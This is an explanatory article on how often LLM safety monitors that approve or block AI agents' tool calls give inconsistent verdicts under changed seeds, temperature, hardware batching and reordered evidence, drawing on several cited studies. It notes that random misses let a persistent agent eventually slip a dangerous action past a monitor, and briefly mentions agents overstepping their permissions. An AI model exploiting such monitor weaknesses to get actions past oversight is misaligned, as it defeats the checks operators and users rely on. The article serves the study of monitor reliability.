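# How consistent language-model safety monitors are across random seeds, prompt orderings and model strength

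## How a language model judges an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or issuing refunds. A safety monitor, which many papers call a guardrail, is a second language model that reads what the agent has done or is about to do and gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. A language model's output is partly random and also depends on the layout of its input, so a monitor can pass an action once and flag the identical action the next time. How often this happens matters more as companies let monitors make decisions that people used to make.

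Agents work in a loop. The user makes a request, and the model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, a call might name a refund function and give an order number and an amount. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next call. The full record of messages, calls and results on one task is called the trajectory.

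Until recently, a person often reviewed an agent's call before it ran. Some coding agents now use a monitor instead, and no person sees most of its verdicts before they take effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported replacing the user with a monitor. It showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of the text of one ordinary permission request. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. OpenAI has a similar monitor for its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen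 and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed a review. The monitor approved 713 of them, and only three ended with a question to the user.

### What the monitor reads

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the monitor as a function of four inputs: the proposed call, the history of earlier calls and results, the user's original request and, where available, the tool descriptions. Monitors in use also receive a policy, the written rules they are to apply. Anthropic's policy is a fixed template with three slots that a customer can edit: a description of the trusted environment, a list of things to block (more than twenty by default) and a list of exceptions. The template also explains how to interpret consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some branches has not authorised a mass deletion. Some monitors also receive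 worked examples, including one of the comparison systems in *ToolSafe*.

Designers disagree about how much of the conversation to show the monitor. Anthropic's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in a web page or a file. As a result, the monitor sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* sees tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. In both designs, the model receives the material as one long text, and the designers have to choose the order and wording of its parts.

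### Kinds of monitor

Anthropic and OpenAI both use general models that follow written instructions. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it first described its system, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking. The alternative is a guard model, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines as a specialised safety model that works alongside the main model without modifying it. Developers built the early guard models to moderate chat, and these models judge agents' actions poorly. Mou and colleagues tested several models on tool calls from one collection of agent records. The chat guard Qwen3Guard recognised under 8% of the harmful calls, and the general model GPT-4o recognised about 60%. Their own guard, which had trained on other domains of the same collection, recognised 94%.

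*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison on 7,369 recorded trajectories from six benchmarks. It reports F1 for the unsafe class, a score out of 100 that is high only when a monitor both finds the unsafe trajectories and rarely flags safe ones. Llama Guard 4, another chat guard, averaged 42, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 84, and a small guard that the team had trained on agent trajectories averaged 88. Specialised training seems to help when the training data resembles what the monitor has to judge.

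A gate is a monitor that decides before an action runs whether to allow it, block it or ask a person, using only the record up to that point. A reviewer of whole trajectories also sees what happened afterwards, which makes some risks easier to spot. For example, an agent might find an internal file, copy it to a shared folder and then create a public link, and each step may look routine on its own. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) reproduces the full prompt of such a reviewer. It contains the user's request, the available context with the source of each piece labelled, the complete trace and an evidence log. The model must consider separately whether the agent stayed within its permission and whether the behaviour was unsafe in itself, and then give one score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that tests on finished records don't cover when to interrupt, which every gate has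 to decide. An unstable verdict in a gate can also determine, for example, whether a payment goes through, whereas in a later review it changes an entry in a report.

Some monitors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes one score for immediate danger and another that also counts risk accumulated over earlier steps. It blocks the action if the first score reaches its threshold, holds it if only the second reaches its own threshold, and otherwise lets it pass. Its scorer is a small recurrent network rather than a language model, but the same rule works on a language model's score. Other monitors write the verdict directly. Anthropic's monitor first answers yes or no in a single token (the unit in which these models generate text, a word or part of one). If that answer is to block, a second pass reasons in writing before giving its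 verdict. Scores let an operator see when a case was close. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 on two runs give opposite verdicts, and the verdicts alone would not show how small the difference was.

These monitors can make two kinds of error. A miss is an unsafe action that the monitor passes as safe, and a false alarm is a safe action that it flags. Anthropic's two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% but raised false alarms on 8.5%, so adding the second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses. OpenAI's gate missed just under 10% of a synthetic set of overeager actions.

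Rates like these don't measure consistency. A monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions may miss the same 17% every time, or it may miss every dangerous action about one time in six. If it misses the same actions every time, an engineer can look for the pattern and fix it. If the misses are random, an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a dangerous action through.

### The agent varies, and so does the monitor

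If someone runs the same task twice and the monitor's verdict changes, the cause may be the agent, since agents behave differently from run to run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that answered questions by searching took between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random generation is, does not fully remove this variation. At temperature zero a model always takes the most probable next token, but *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour over a whole task may still vary from identical starting conditions. For models that write tool calls, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning produced 11 to 58 times as much variation, measured in standard deviations,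 as rerunning the same prompt.

All of that is agent variation. Monitor variation is the difference between a monitor's verdicts when it repeatedly judges the same record, either a saved trajectory or a saved proposal with its context. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) write the verdict as a function of a policy and a trajectory, and change only the policy. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) did the equivalent for a related task, comparing two chat answers. He generated and stored every answer once, then had each judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs in an evaluation) assess the stored text ten times. From here on, we discuss monitor variation and mention agent variation only where the two are easily confused.

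Several conditions can vary when a monitor judges the same record more than once. The sampling seed, a number that fixes the random choices during generation, can change. The hardware can also vary, since a cloud service may send the same request to different machines or process it alongside different requests, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change a close decision. In both cases the monitor receives exactly the same text. The operator can also reorder the evidence or rephrase the policy, which changes the text but not its content.

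Researchers partly decide for themselves which changes to a monitor's input count as changes in content. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, allow the items in an evidence packet to be reordered but not the turns of a conversation, because the order of the turns is part of what happened. Weng and colleagues make a similar distinction for wording. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" preserves a rule's meaning, whereas replacing it with "should avoid" weakens the rule, and a monitor ought to respond to that change.

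### Measuring disagreement

In a hypothetical example, a shop runs a support agent under a policy that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, with an exception for faulty goods. On day 34, a customer writes that a kettle has begun to leak, and the agent proposes a $60 refund. It is unclear from the policy whether a leak in the fifth week counts as a fault. The shop submits the same saved policy, conversation and proposed call to its gate many times. The gate blocks the refund in 70% of the runs and allows it in the rest.

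If a gate blocks an action with probability p, the chance that the first of two independent runs blocks it and the second allows it is p(1−p). The reverse is equally likely, so the two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p), or 0.42 for the kettle. Bounite and Iklassov prove the same formula, averaged over many cases, for the outcomes of agent benchmarks. The value is zero when the gate always decides the same way and peaks at one half when p is 0.5. It falls slowly as p moves away from 0.5, so a gate that blocks an action nine times in ten still gives different decisions on 18% of pairs of runs. If the gate can also answer "ask a person", the chance of disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three answers.

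Suppose the gate judges 100 proposed actions. It always blocks 10 of them, always allows 70, and blocks each of the other 20 with probability 0.7. A flip is a change of verdict between two runs on the same action, and the flip rate is the share of actions that flip. Each of those 20 actions flips with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the expected number of flips is 20 × 0.42 = 8.4 and the expected flip rate is 8.4%. With more than two runs, the usual estimate averages over all pairs of runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and if the gate blocks an action seven times and allows it three times, the verdicts differ in 21 of those pairs.

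Most of this disagreement between runs doesn't show in the total number of blocks. Each run blocks 24 actions on average, the 10 certain ones and 14 of the 20 uncertain ones. Between two runs, an average of 4.2 actions change from block to allow and 4.2 from allow to block. If the shop replays the same 100 proposals on Monday and Tuesday, it may well count 24 blocks both times, even though four customers have lost a refund and four others have gained one. With identical input, the two kinds of change are equally likely at any block probability, not just 0.7.

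Real data can look much like the invented case. In a pilot with 50 prompts, Ayyagari's judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80% of the items. On the remaining 20%, 32.2% of the pairs of runs disagreed, for an overall flip rate of 6.4%, but the same chat model won the comparison in every run. In an agent benchmark, Bounite and Iklassov found changes that cancelled out completely. Variation in the agent, rather than the judge, changed 7% of the outcomes between two runs, but the attack success rate stayed at 8.2%.

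The repeat floor, which some papers call jitter or the noise floor, is the flip rate between runs with identical input. The excess flip rate measures the effect of a change to the input, and is the flip rate after the change minus the repeat floor. Suppose the shop moves the policy from the top of the prompt to the bottom, and 13 of the 100 verdicts then differ from those of an earlier run. About 8.4 of them would have differed anyway, so the excess flip rate is 4.6 percentage points. Weng and colleagues use the excess flip rate as their main measure and estimate the floor from three identical runs at temperature zero.

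Bounite and Iklassov describe how subtracting the floor can hide a real change. If a change moves the probability of a given verdict from 0.5 to 0.6, the old and new versions disagree on half of all pairs, as often as two runs of the old version do, so the excess is zero. The excess can also be negative. If a new wording raises the kettle's chance of a block from 0.7 to 0.9, the versions disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, which is below the floor of 0.42, even though the customer is worse off. A small excess is therefore weak evidence that a change is harmless. Running each version repeatedly and comparing how often it blocks each action gives better evidence.

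The split rate, which Ayyagari calls the waver fraction, is the share of actions that receive at least two different verdicts over a stated number of runs. Any report of the rate has to include the number of runs, because each additional run gives an uncertain action another chance to receive a different verdict. For the shop's 100 actions, the expected values are as follows.

| Identical runs | Chance that one uncertain action splits | Split rate, all 100 actions | Flip rate, all 100 actions |
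|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 97% | 19.4% | 8.4% |

The gate is the same in every row. A reader who compares one study's split rate over ten runs with another study's flip rate could conclude that the first monitor is more than twice as erratic as the second, even if both are equally erratic. The gap is just as large in practice. When Bounite and Iklassov tested one gate with reordered evidence, the split rate over eleven orders was 17%, and the flip rate between two random orders was 7%.

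## Different verdicts on identical inputs

The gate in the refund example blocks the kettle refund in 70% of runs and allows it in the rest, although its input never changes. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a language model normally picks each token partly at random. Another part comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and it remains even when the operator turns off the random selection.

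### From token probabilities to a verdict

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each new token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits are converted into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Suppose the gate answers in a single token, with a probability of 0.7 for "block" and 0.3 for "allow". The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns "block" if the number is below 0.7. The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine whose starting value, the sampling seed, determines all of its output. The verdict therefore stays the same if the seed and the probabilities do, but if every run has a new seed, the gate allows the refund about three times in ten.

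Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the kettle's probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.5 they become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16, and the flip rate falls from 42% to 26%. At 0.3 the block probability is 0.94 and the flip rate is 11%. At zero the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one, so this gate would always block.

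Many monitors write out their reasoning before the verdict, as the second stage of Anthropic's monitor does. The chance of a block is then a sum over all the reasoning texts r that the gate might write:

P(block) = Σ P(r) × P(block | r)

Suppose 70% of these texts begin with the 30-day limit and the other 30% begin with the leak. A text that focuses on the deadline will almost certainly end in "block", and one that argues that a leak is a fault will almost certainly end in "allow". Two runs will then give different verdicts 42% of the time, even though the final token has a probability close to one in every run. An operator who looked only at that probability would think the verdict was nearly certain.

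When the gate writes out its reasoning before the verdict, taking the most probable token at each step (temperature zero) may not produce the verdict that sampling would give most often. If the deadline argument can open with any of several words, each with a probability of at most 25%, and the leak argument always opens with the same word, at 30%, the gate will start with the leak and allow the refund every time, even if the deadline argument is more likely overall.

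Consistent with this, Mou and colleagues found that trained guard models had much lower average token entropy than general models. Token entropy is zero when one next token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Of two guards built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, ShieldAgent had low entropy throughout its output, while the team's own TS-Guard had low entropy mainly at the final judgment and higher entropy in its reasoning. The team considers the higher entropy in reasoning an advantage because it leaves room for exploration. The analysis covers entropy, not repeated verdicts. Low entropy at the last token is weak evidence of consistency, since the reasoning gate in the refund example also has it, but ShieldAgent's low entropy throughout is better evidence.

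### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. Each logit depends on many long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into parts, and a different split gives a slightly different logit.

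These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model answering the same question on two system configurations. In one run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on.

The order of the arithmetic changes mainly because of other people's requests. A provider groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch's size partly determines how kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, split a sum. The size depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer can see or control. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads within the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because its engineers multiplied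 the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time, but when they computed one row alone and then together with 2,047 others, the results for that row differed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also finds the thread-timing explanation incomplete. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can write kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote deterministic kernels and measured their effect. With the standard software, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout, but generation was slower. A smaller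 model on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version, about 60% longer. The kernels guarantee the same result only on the same hardware and software version, so an upgrade can still change a verdict.

More precise arithmetic is another remedy. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, the output text differed between configurations on more than 90% of problems in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, the team stored the model in 16 bits and computed in 32, which kept the share of problems with differing texts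 below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

In the BF16 test, the model's accuracy on those mathematics problems had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 12 configurations, which suggests that most differences in wording did not change the answer. This figure can understate how often individual answers flipped, since opposite changes can cancel out. Reasoning models were more susceptible to rounding differences than the others, because they write longer texts and their two most likely tokens are often close in probability. By the same logic, rounding can change the verdict at several hundred points in a gate that reasons for several hundred tokens, compared with one point in a gate that answers in a single token.

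The largest repeated-run experiment on temperature zero tested agents, which write still longer texts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent programs on 500 software-repair tasks. They ran every setup ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends, for 60,000 trajectories in all. At temperature zero, the share of tasks solved still had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points between runs, no smaller than at the recommended temperatures. Temperature zero did delay the first difference between runs. For one model, the median position of the first differing token moved from the 5th to the 56th.

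In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens about a task, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. These are agents rather than monitors, and their tools may add variation, but a monitor's reasoning can branch in the same way.

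Bjarnason and colleagues also found that temperature zero can reduce quality. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero, although another model showed no significant difference. An operator who sets a monitor's temperature to zero for consistency should therefore check that its error rates have not risen. The verdicts may still differ between runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists using models as judges among the practices that wrongly rely on temperature zero to make outputs repeatable.

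### What a seed controls on a hosted model

Some hosted services let the customer set a seed as well as a temperature. The seed fixes only the random draws used to sample tokens. The provider still chooses the batch, the GPU, the number format and the software version. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so the seed has no effect, and running a monitor with five different seeds is the same as repeating one run five times.

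At temperatures above zero, a fixed seed removes most of the variation but not all of it. Suppose the random draw for the kettle is 0.69995. The gate blocks if the block probability is exactly 0.7, but allows if rounding in a different batch lowers that probability to 0.6999. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem as a small shift in all the token probabilities, which may matter at any temperature. In a long reasoning text, one changed token also changes the probabilities for every later draw.

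A fixed seed can make a borderline case look clear-cut. If the shop chooses a seed whose draw is 0.85, its gate will allow the refund on nearly every rerun, and a test with only that seed will show a repeat floor near zero. With another seed, the gate would have blocked the refund just as regularly. An evaluator has to vary the seed to measure how much the verdicts depend on chance. A fixed seed is useful for other purposes, such as tracing the cause of a particular verdict.

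### How often repeated runs disagree

The most detailed measurements across seeds concern how chat models respond to harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 such requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen's "flip rate", a split rate over five runs, is the share of requests that received more than one label across the five seeds.

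| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

The chance that two runs disagree is lower than these figures. Five runs make ten pairs, and when a request splits, at least four of those pairs disagree (when one label differs from the other four) and at most eight. The average of 19.4% at temperature 1 therefore means that two runs disagree between 7.8% and 15.5% of the time, and the 7.8% at temperature zero means they disagree between 3.1% and 6.2% of the time. Having a third label, partial help, also raises the figures. Over all 20 runs per request, 24.9% of requests split with three labels, compared with 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance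 and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

Larsen's models were answering requests rather than judging an agent's actions, so these rates do not predict a monitor's. A smaller check in the same study is more relevant because it tested a model that classifies fixed text. For some requests, all five responses at temperature zero were identical character for character, so any difference in their labels came from the judge. The judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, gave mixed labels to one of 643 such sets from Llama and nine of 154 from Qwen 2.5. It was far less consistent on Qwen's responses than on Llama's, which means that a repeat floor depends on both the monitor and the cases.

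Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) tested judges directly, but on the related task of choosing the better of two chat answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict for that pair. This is a third meaning of "flip rate". By this measure, the kettle's flip rate is 30%, although two runs on it disagree 42% of the time. In general, the chance that two runs disagree is between one and two times the share of minority verdicts.

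The disagreement was concentrated in a few comparisons. The median pair had 4% or 6% minority verdicts, depending on the judge, while eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% for each judge. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so ordinary comparisons may be more stable. At temperature zero, with ten runs per pair, the average share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to batching and rounding at the provider. However, the experiment randomised which answer came first, so some of the variation may reflect answer order rather than chance.

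*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a small repeat check of o4-mini as a judge of agents' actions. The judge scores an agent's next action as faithful to its instructions and observations, incomplete, or based on made-up information. The check used 160 saved actions, spread about evenly over the three scores, and compared each of two runs at temperature 1 with a run at temperature 0. The scores matched on 84.9% and 81.9% of the actions, so about 15% and 18% changed. The task resembles monitoring, but the scores concern made-up information rather than safety, and an even spread probably includes a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary use would. Because the runs compared also differed in temperature, the results do not give a repeat floor at either setting. Researchers have measured such floors for safety monitors mainly as a baseline for experiments that change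 the order of the evidence or the wording of the policy.

### Outputs without a readable verdict

Software has to extract the verdict from the monitor's text, and sometimes it finds none, for example because the reasoning reached the length limit. Larsen's program took whichever of the three label words appeared first in each of the judge's outputs and excluded outputs with none, which were fewer than 0.1% of the total. In the *MIRAGE-Bench* check, no whole number out of 160 gives 84.9%, but 135 out of 159 does, so one output may be missing there too.

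When more outputs are unreadable, how the evaluator treats them can change the flip rate. Suppose a gate judges 100 actions twice. Eight receive opposite verdicts, and another five have an unreadable output in one of the two runs. If the evaluator drops those five, the flip rate is 8 out of 95, or 8.4%. If an unreadable output counts as a third verdict, the rate is 13%. If the gate blocks an action when its output is unreadable, and it allowed four of the five in the other run, the rate is 12%.

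The remedies also differ. A stricter output format or a higher length limit can often fix unreadable outputs, but neither would settle whether a leak in the fifth week counts as a fault. If an evaluator reports the eight flips and the five failures separately, readers can work out the effect under any rule for handling failures. The extraction rule also needs checking, because a program that takes the first label it finds would record "I would not block this, so allow" as a block. A change in phrasing between two runs would then look like a change of verdict.

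## Different verdicts when the evidence is reordered

The shop's gate reads the refund policy, the conversation about the kettle and the proposed $60 refund, and nothing in the case determines what order they should come in. If the shop's software moved the policy from the top to the bottom, a person would still see the same case. But the language model would receive a different input, and its probabilities of "block" and "allow" could change by far more than rounding would explain.

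### Seven gates and 98 proposed actions

Bounite and Iklassov ran the most direct test of this effect on gates. They took 98 proposed tool calls with real consequences from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service conversations. For each call, they built a structured file containing the policy, the conversation and the call itself, and asked seven models to allow the call, block it or ask the user. They then shuffled the parts of the file and asked again, keeping the content identical byte for byte and the conversation turns in order.

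The researchers gave five of the models each file in a standard order and in ten random orders. They gave K2-Horizon-375B the standard order and eight random ones. They added Gemini 3.8 Flash later and, because of its cost, gave it only six random orders. They also submitted the standard order more than once to measure the repeat floor.

| Gate | Orders seen | Split rate across orders | Splits on identical repeats | Flip rate, two random orders |
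|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7% | 1 of 98 | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17% | 0 of 98 | 7% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 26% | 4 of 97 | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 65% | 0 of 98 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 89% | 2 of 98 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 90% | 0 of 98 | 39% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 91% | 0 of 98 | 39% |

The gates rarely changed a decision when they saw the same file again, so chance explains little of the disagreement between orders. Four gates never did, yet they gave different decisions on 17% to 91% of the proposals when the order of the evidence changed.

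The split rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the gates were run on different numbers of orders. On the same seven orders, Gemini 3.8 Flash split on 7% of the proposals and the other six on 13% to 85%. Gemini is still the most stable, but its lead over the next model shrinks from ten percentage points to six, or about six proposals. Qwen3.8-27B and K2-Horizon-375B have almost the same flip rate between two random orders (7% and 8%), although their split rates are nine points apart. Qwen3.5-9B has the lowest split rate of the weakest three but the highest flip rate.

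When a gate saw the identical presentation twice, its decisions differed in at most 2.8% of pairs. Gemini's rate was 1%, which leaves an excess flip rate of about two percentage points when the evidence is reordered. Qwen3.8-27B's rate was zero, so its entire 7% flip rate under reordering is excess.

The two rates together also show how evenly a gate's decisions divided. Qwen3.8-27B split on 17% of the proposals and flipped on 7%, so on a proposal that split, two random orders disagreed about 40% of the time. If a single dissenting order had caused each split, at most nine of the 45 pairs of random orders would disagree, or 20%. The 40% rate corresponds to two or three dissenting orders out of ten, so the decisions on these proposals were about as uncertain as the one on the kettle refund.

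### Which decisions changed

For the three most stable gates, every split was between allow and block, as were 70 of Qwen3.5-9B's 87 splits. The other three weak gates mostly moved between allow and ask, which accounted for 92% of the splits for Gemma-3-27B, 85% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. When a gate moves between allow and block, the order of the evidence determines whether the action happens, and no person reviews it. A move between allow and ask is usually less serious, but the action still runs without review under one order and goes to a person first under another.

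The splits between allow and block may not show that the problem extends beyond borderline cases. Bounite and Iklassov conclude that it does, because a gate that was unsure could have answered "ask". But a model that seldom answers "ask" may go straight from allow to block on a close case, as the kettle gate would.

The overall rates are also a poor guide to refusals, which are the reason for having a gate. If "ask" and "block" both count as refusals, Qwen3.8-27B refused only five proposals in the standard order. Across all eleven orders, it always allowed 80 proposals, always refused one, and refused the other 17 in some orders but not in others. Two random orders agreed on 93% of the proposals, but nearly all of that agreement was on actions that the gate always allowed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did somewhat better. It refused 11 proposals at least once, and four of those every time.

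The experiment has no correct answers to compare the decisions with. When a gate allows a call under one order and blocks it under another, at least one of the decisions is presumably wrong, but the data do not show which. The proposals also come from a single source, and split rates could be higher or lower for a gate that reads a coding agent's shell commands and file paths instead of refund requests. With only 98 proposals, a measured split rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 14% on similar cases. Untested orders could produce more splits.

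Most gates in use probably receive evidence in one order, because a developer writes the template once, so their operators would not notice these flips from day to day. Order dependence would appear when someone revised the template, or when a gate tested under one layout went into use under another. Decisions in the standard order are also not necessarily typical of decisions in other orders. Mistral-Nemo-12B's decision in the standard order differed from its majority decision over the random orders on 42 of 88 proposals, excluding ties, compared with 2 of 98 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Querying a model with several orders and acting only when the answers agree reduces such contradictions but leaves more cases undecided.

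### Which orders carry meaning

Bounite and Iklassov use the term decision noninterference for the requirement that details which carry no information about the question must not affect a verdict. Formally, let y(c, n) be the verdict on case c when the irrelevant details take the value n. The requirement holds if, for every case c and any two values n and n′, y(c, n) and y(c, n′) have the same probability distribution.

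The idea comes from computer security. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described noninterference as a condition for secrecy. It requires that users without clearance see the same outputs whatever a user with secret clearance does on the machine. Bounite and Iklassov apply the condition to trustworthiness instead, so that an input nobody has reason to trust, such as an arbitrary order, cannot affect a result people rely on.

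The requirement applies to the distribution of verdicts, so a gate can satisfy it even if its decisions vary from run to run. Suppose the kettle gate blocks the refund in 70% of runs with the policy first. It satisfies the requirement for these two orders if it also blocks in 70% of runs with the policy last, and violates it if it blocks in 90%. A single run cannot reveal a violation. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, one run of each order is enough to show a violation when the verdicts differ. Otherwise an evaluator has to run each order repeatedly and compare how often the gate blocks. Equal frequencies under the orders tested do not guarantee equal frequencies under the others. A gate that blocks everything also satisfies the requirement, so meeting it does not show that a gate is accurate.

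Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the claim. If the shop claims that a certain model enforces its refund policy, the order of the file should not matter, and a verdict that changes with the order is evidence against the claim. The shop could instead claim only that its gate works when the policy is at the top of the file. That narrower claim is easier to support, but it no longer applies if a developer moves the policy.

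The evidence files were in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Its standard, Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (2017), distinguishes objects, which are unordered collections of named members, from arrays, which are ordered sequences. The policy and the proposed call are naturally members of an object, while the turns of a conversation belong in an array. Ordinary software can look up an object's members by name, regardless of their order. Bray notes that some programs for reading JSON reveal the order of members and others don't, and that software whose behaviour doesn't depend on the order is unaffected by this difference. A language model, however, receives the file as running text, so it always receives the members in a particular order.

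Even for JSON objects, the format does not settle whether order has meaning. In a discussion among standards developers, *[Json] Response to Statement from W3C TAG*, one contributor argues that an object's members do occur in a specific order, and that whatever interprets the file might give that order a meaning. The contributor adds that a second JSON standard, ECMA-404, dropped the statement that objects are unordered. So whoever designs the evidence file has to decide which orders mean something.

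The sequence of messages in a conversation usually affects their meaning. A customer who writes "cancel the order" and then "wait, keep it" wants the goods, but one who sends the same messages in reverse does not. A monitor reviewing a proposed cancellation should give different verdicts in the two cases. Sequence also matters in search results ranked by relevance and in policies where the first rule that applies overrides the others.

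A log with a timestamp on every entry is a less clear case. Shuffling it removes no information, because a reader can restore the order from the timestamps, but it makes the log harder to read, and a person might also make mistakes with it. If the evaluator had declared the order irrelevant, a changed verdict would violate decision noninterference. It would show that the monitor failed to reconstruct the sequence, though, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to whether the policy or the conversation comes first.

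Reordering can also break references between parts of the prompt. If the policy includes the phrase "check the message above", moving the message below the policy leaves the phrase referring to nothing or to the wrong text. Evaluators have to replace such phrases with names before shuffling, or the test changes the meaning of the evidence as well as its order.

The order of the prompt is not evidence about the customer or about whether the kettle is faulty. A developer might object that order always conveys emphasis, and that putting the policy last means the model reads it just before deciding. That may be a good reason to choose a layout.

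### Why position matters to a language model

Part of the explanation is attention, the step in which a model updates its representation of each token with information from other tokens. Each representation is a list of numbers, and attention updates it in every layer of the model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) explains that attention does not register order by itself, apart from the effect of masking, so designers add information about each token's position. Most language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones.

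Suppose the shop's file begins with the proposed refund and ends with the policy. The model forms its representation of the refund before it reaches the 30-day limit, and it cannot revise that representation afterwards. It can compare the refund with the policy only later, as it processes the policy and gives its verdict, and it has to use the original representation of the refund.

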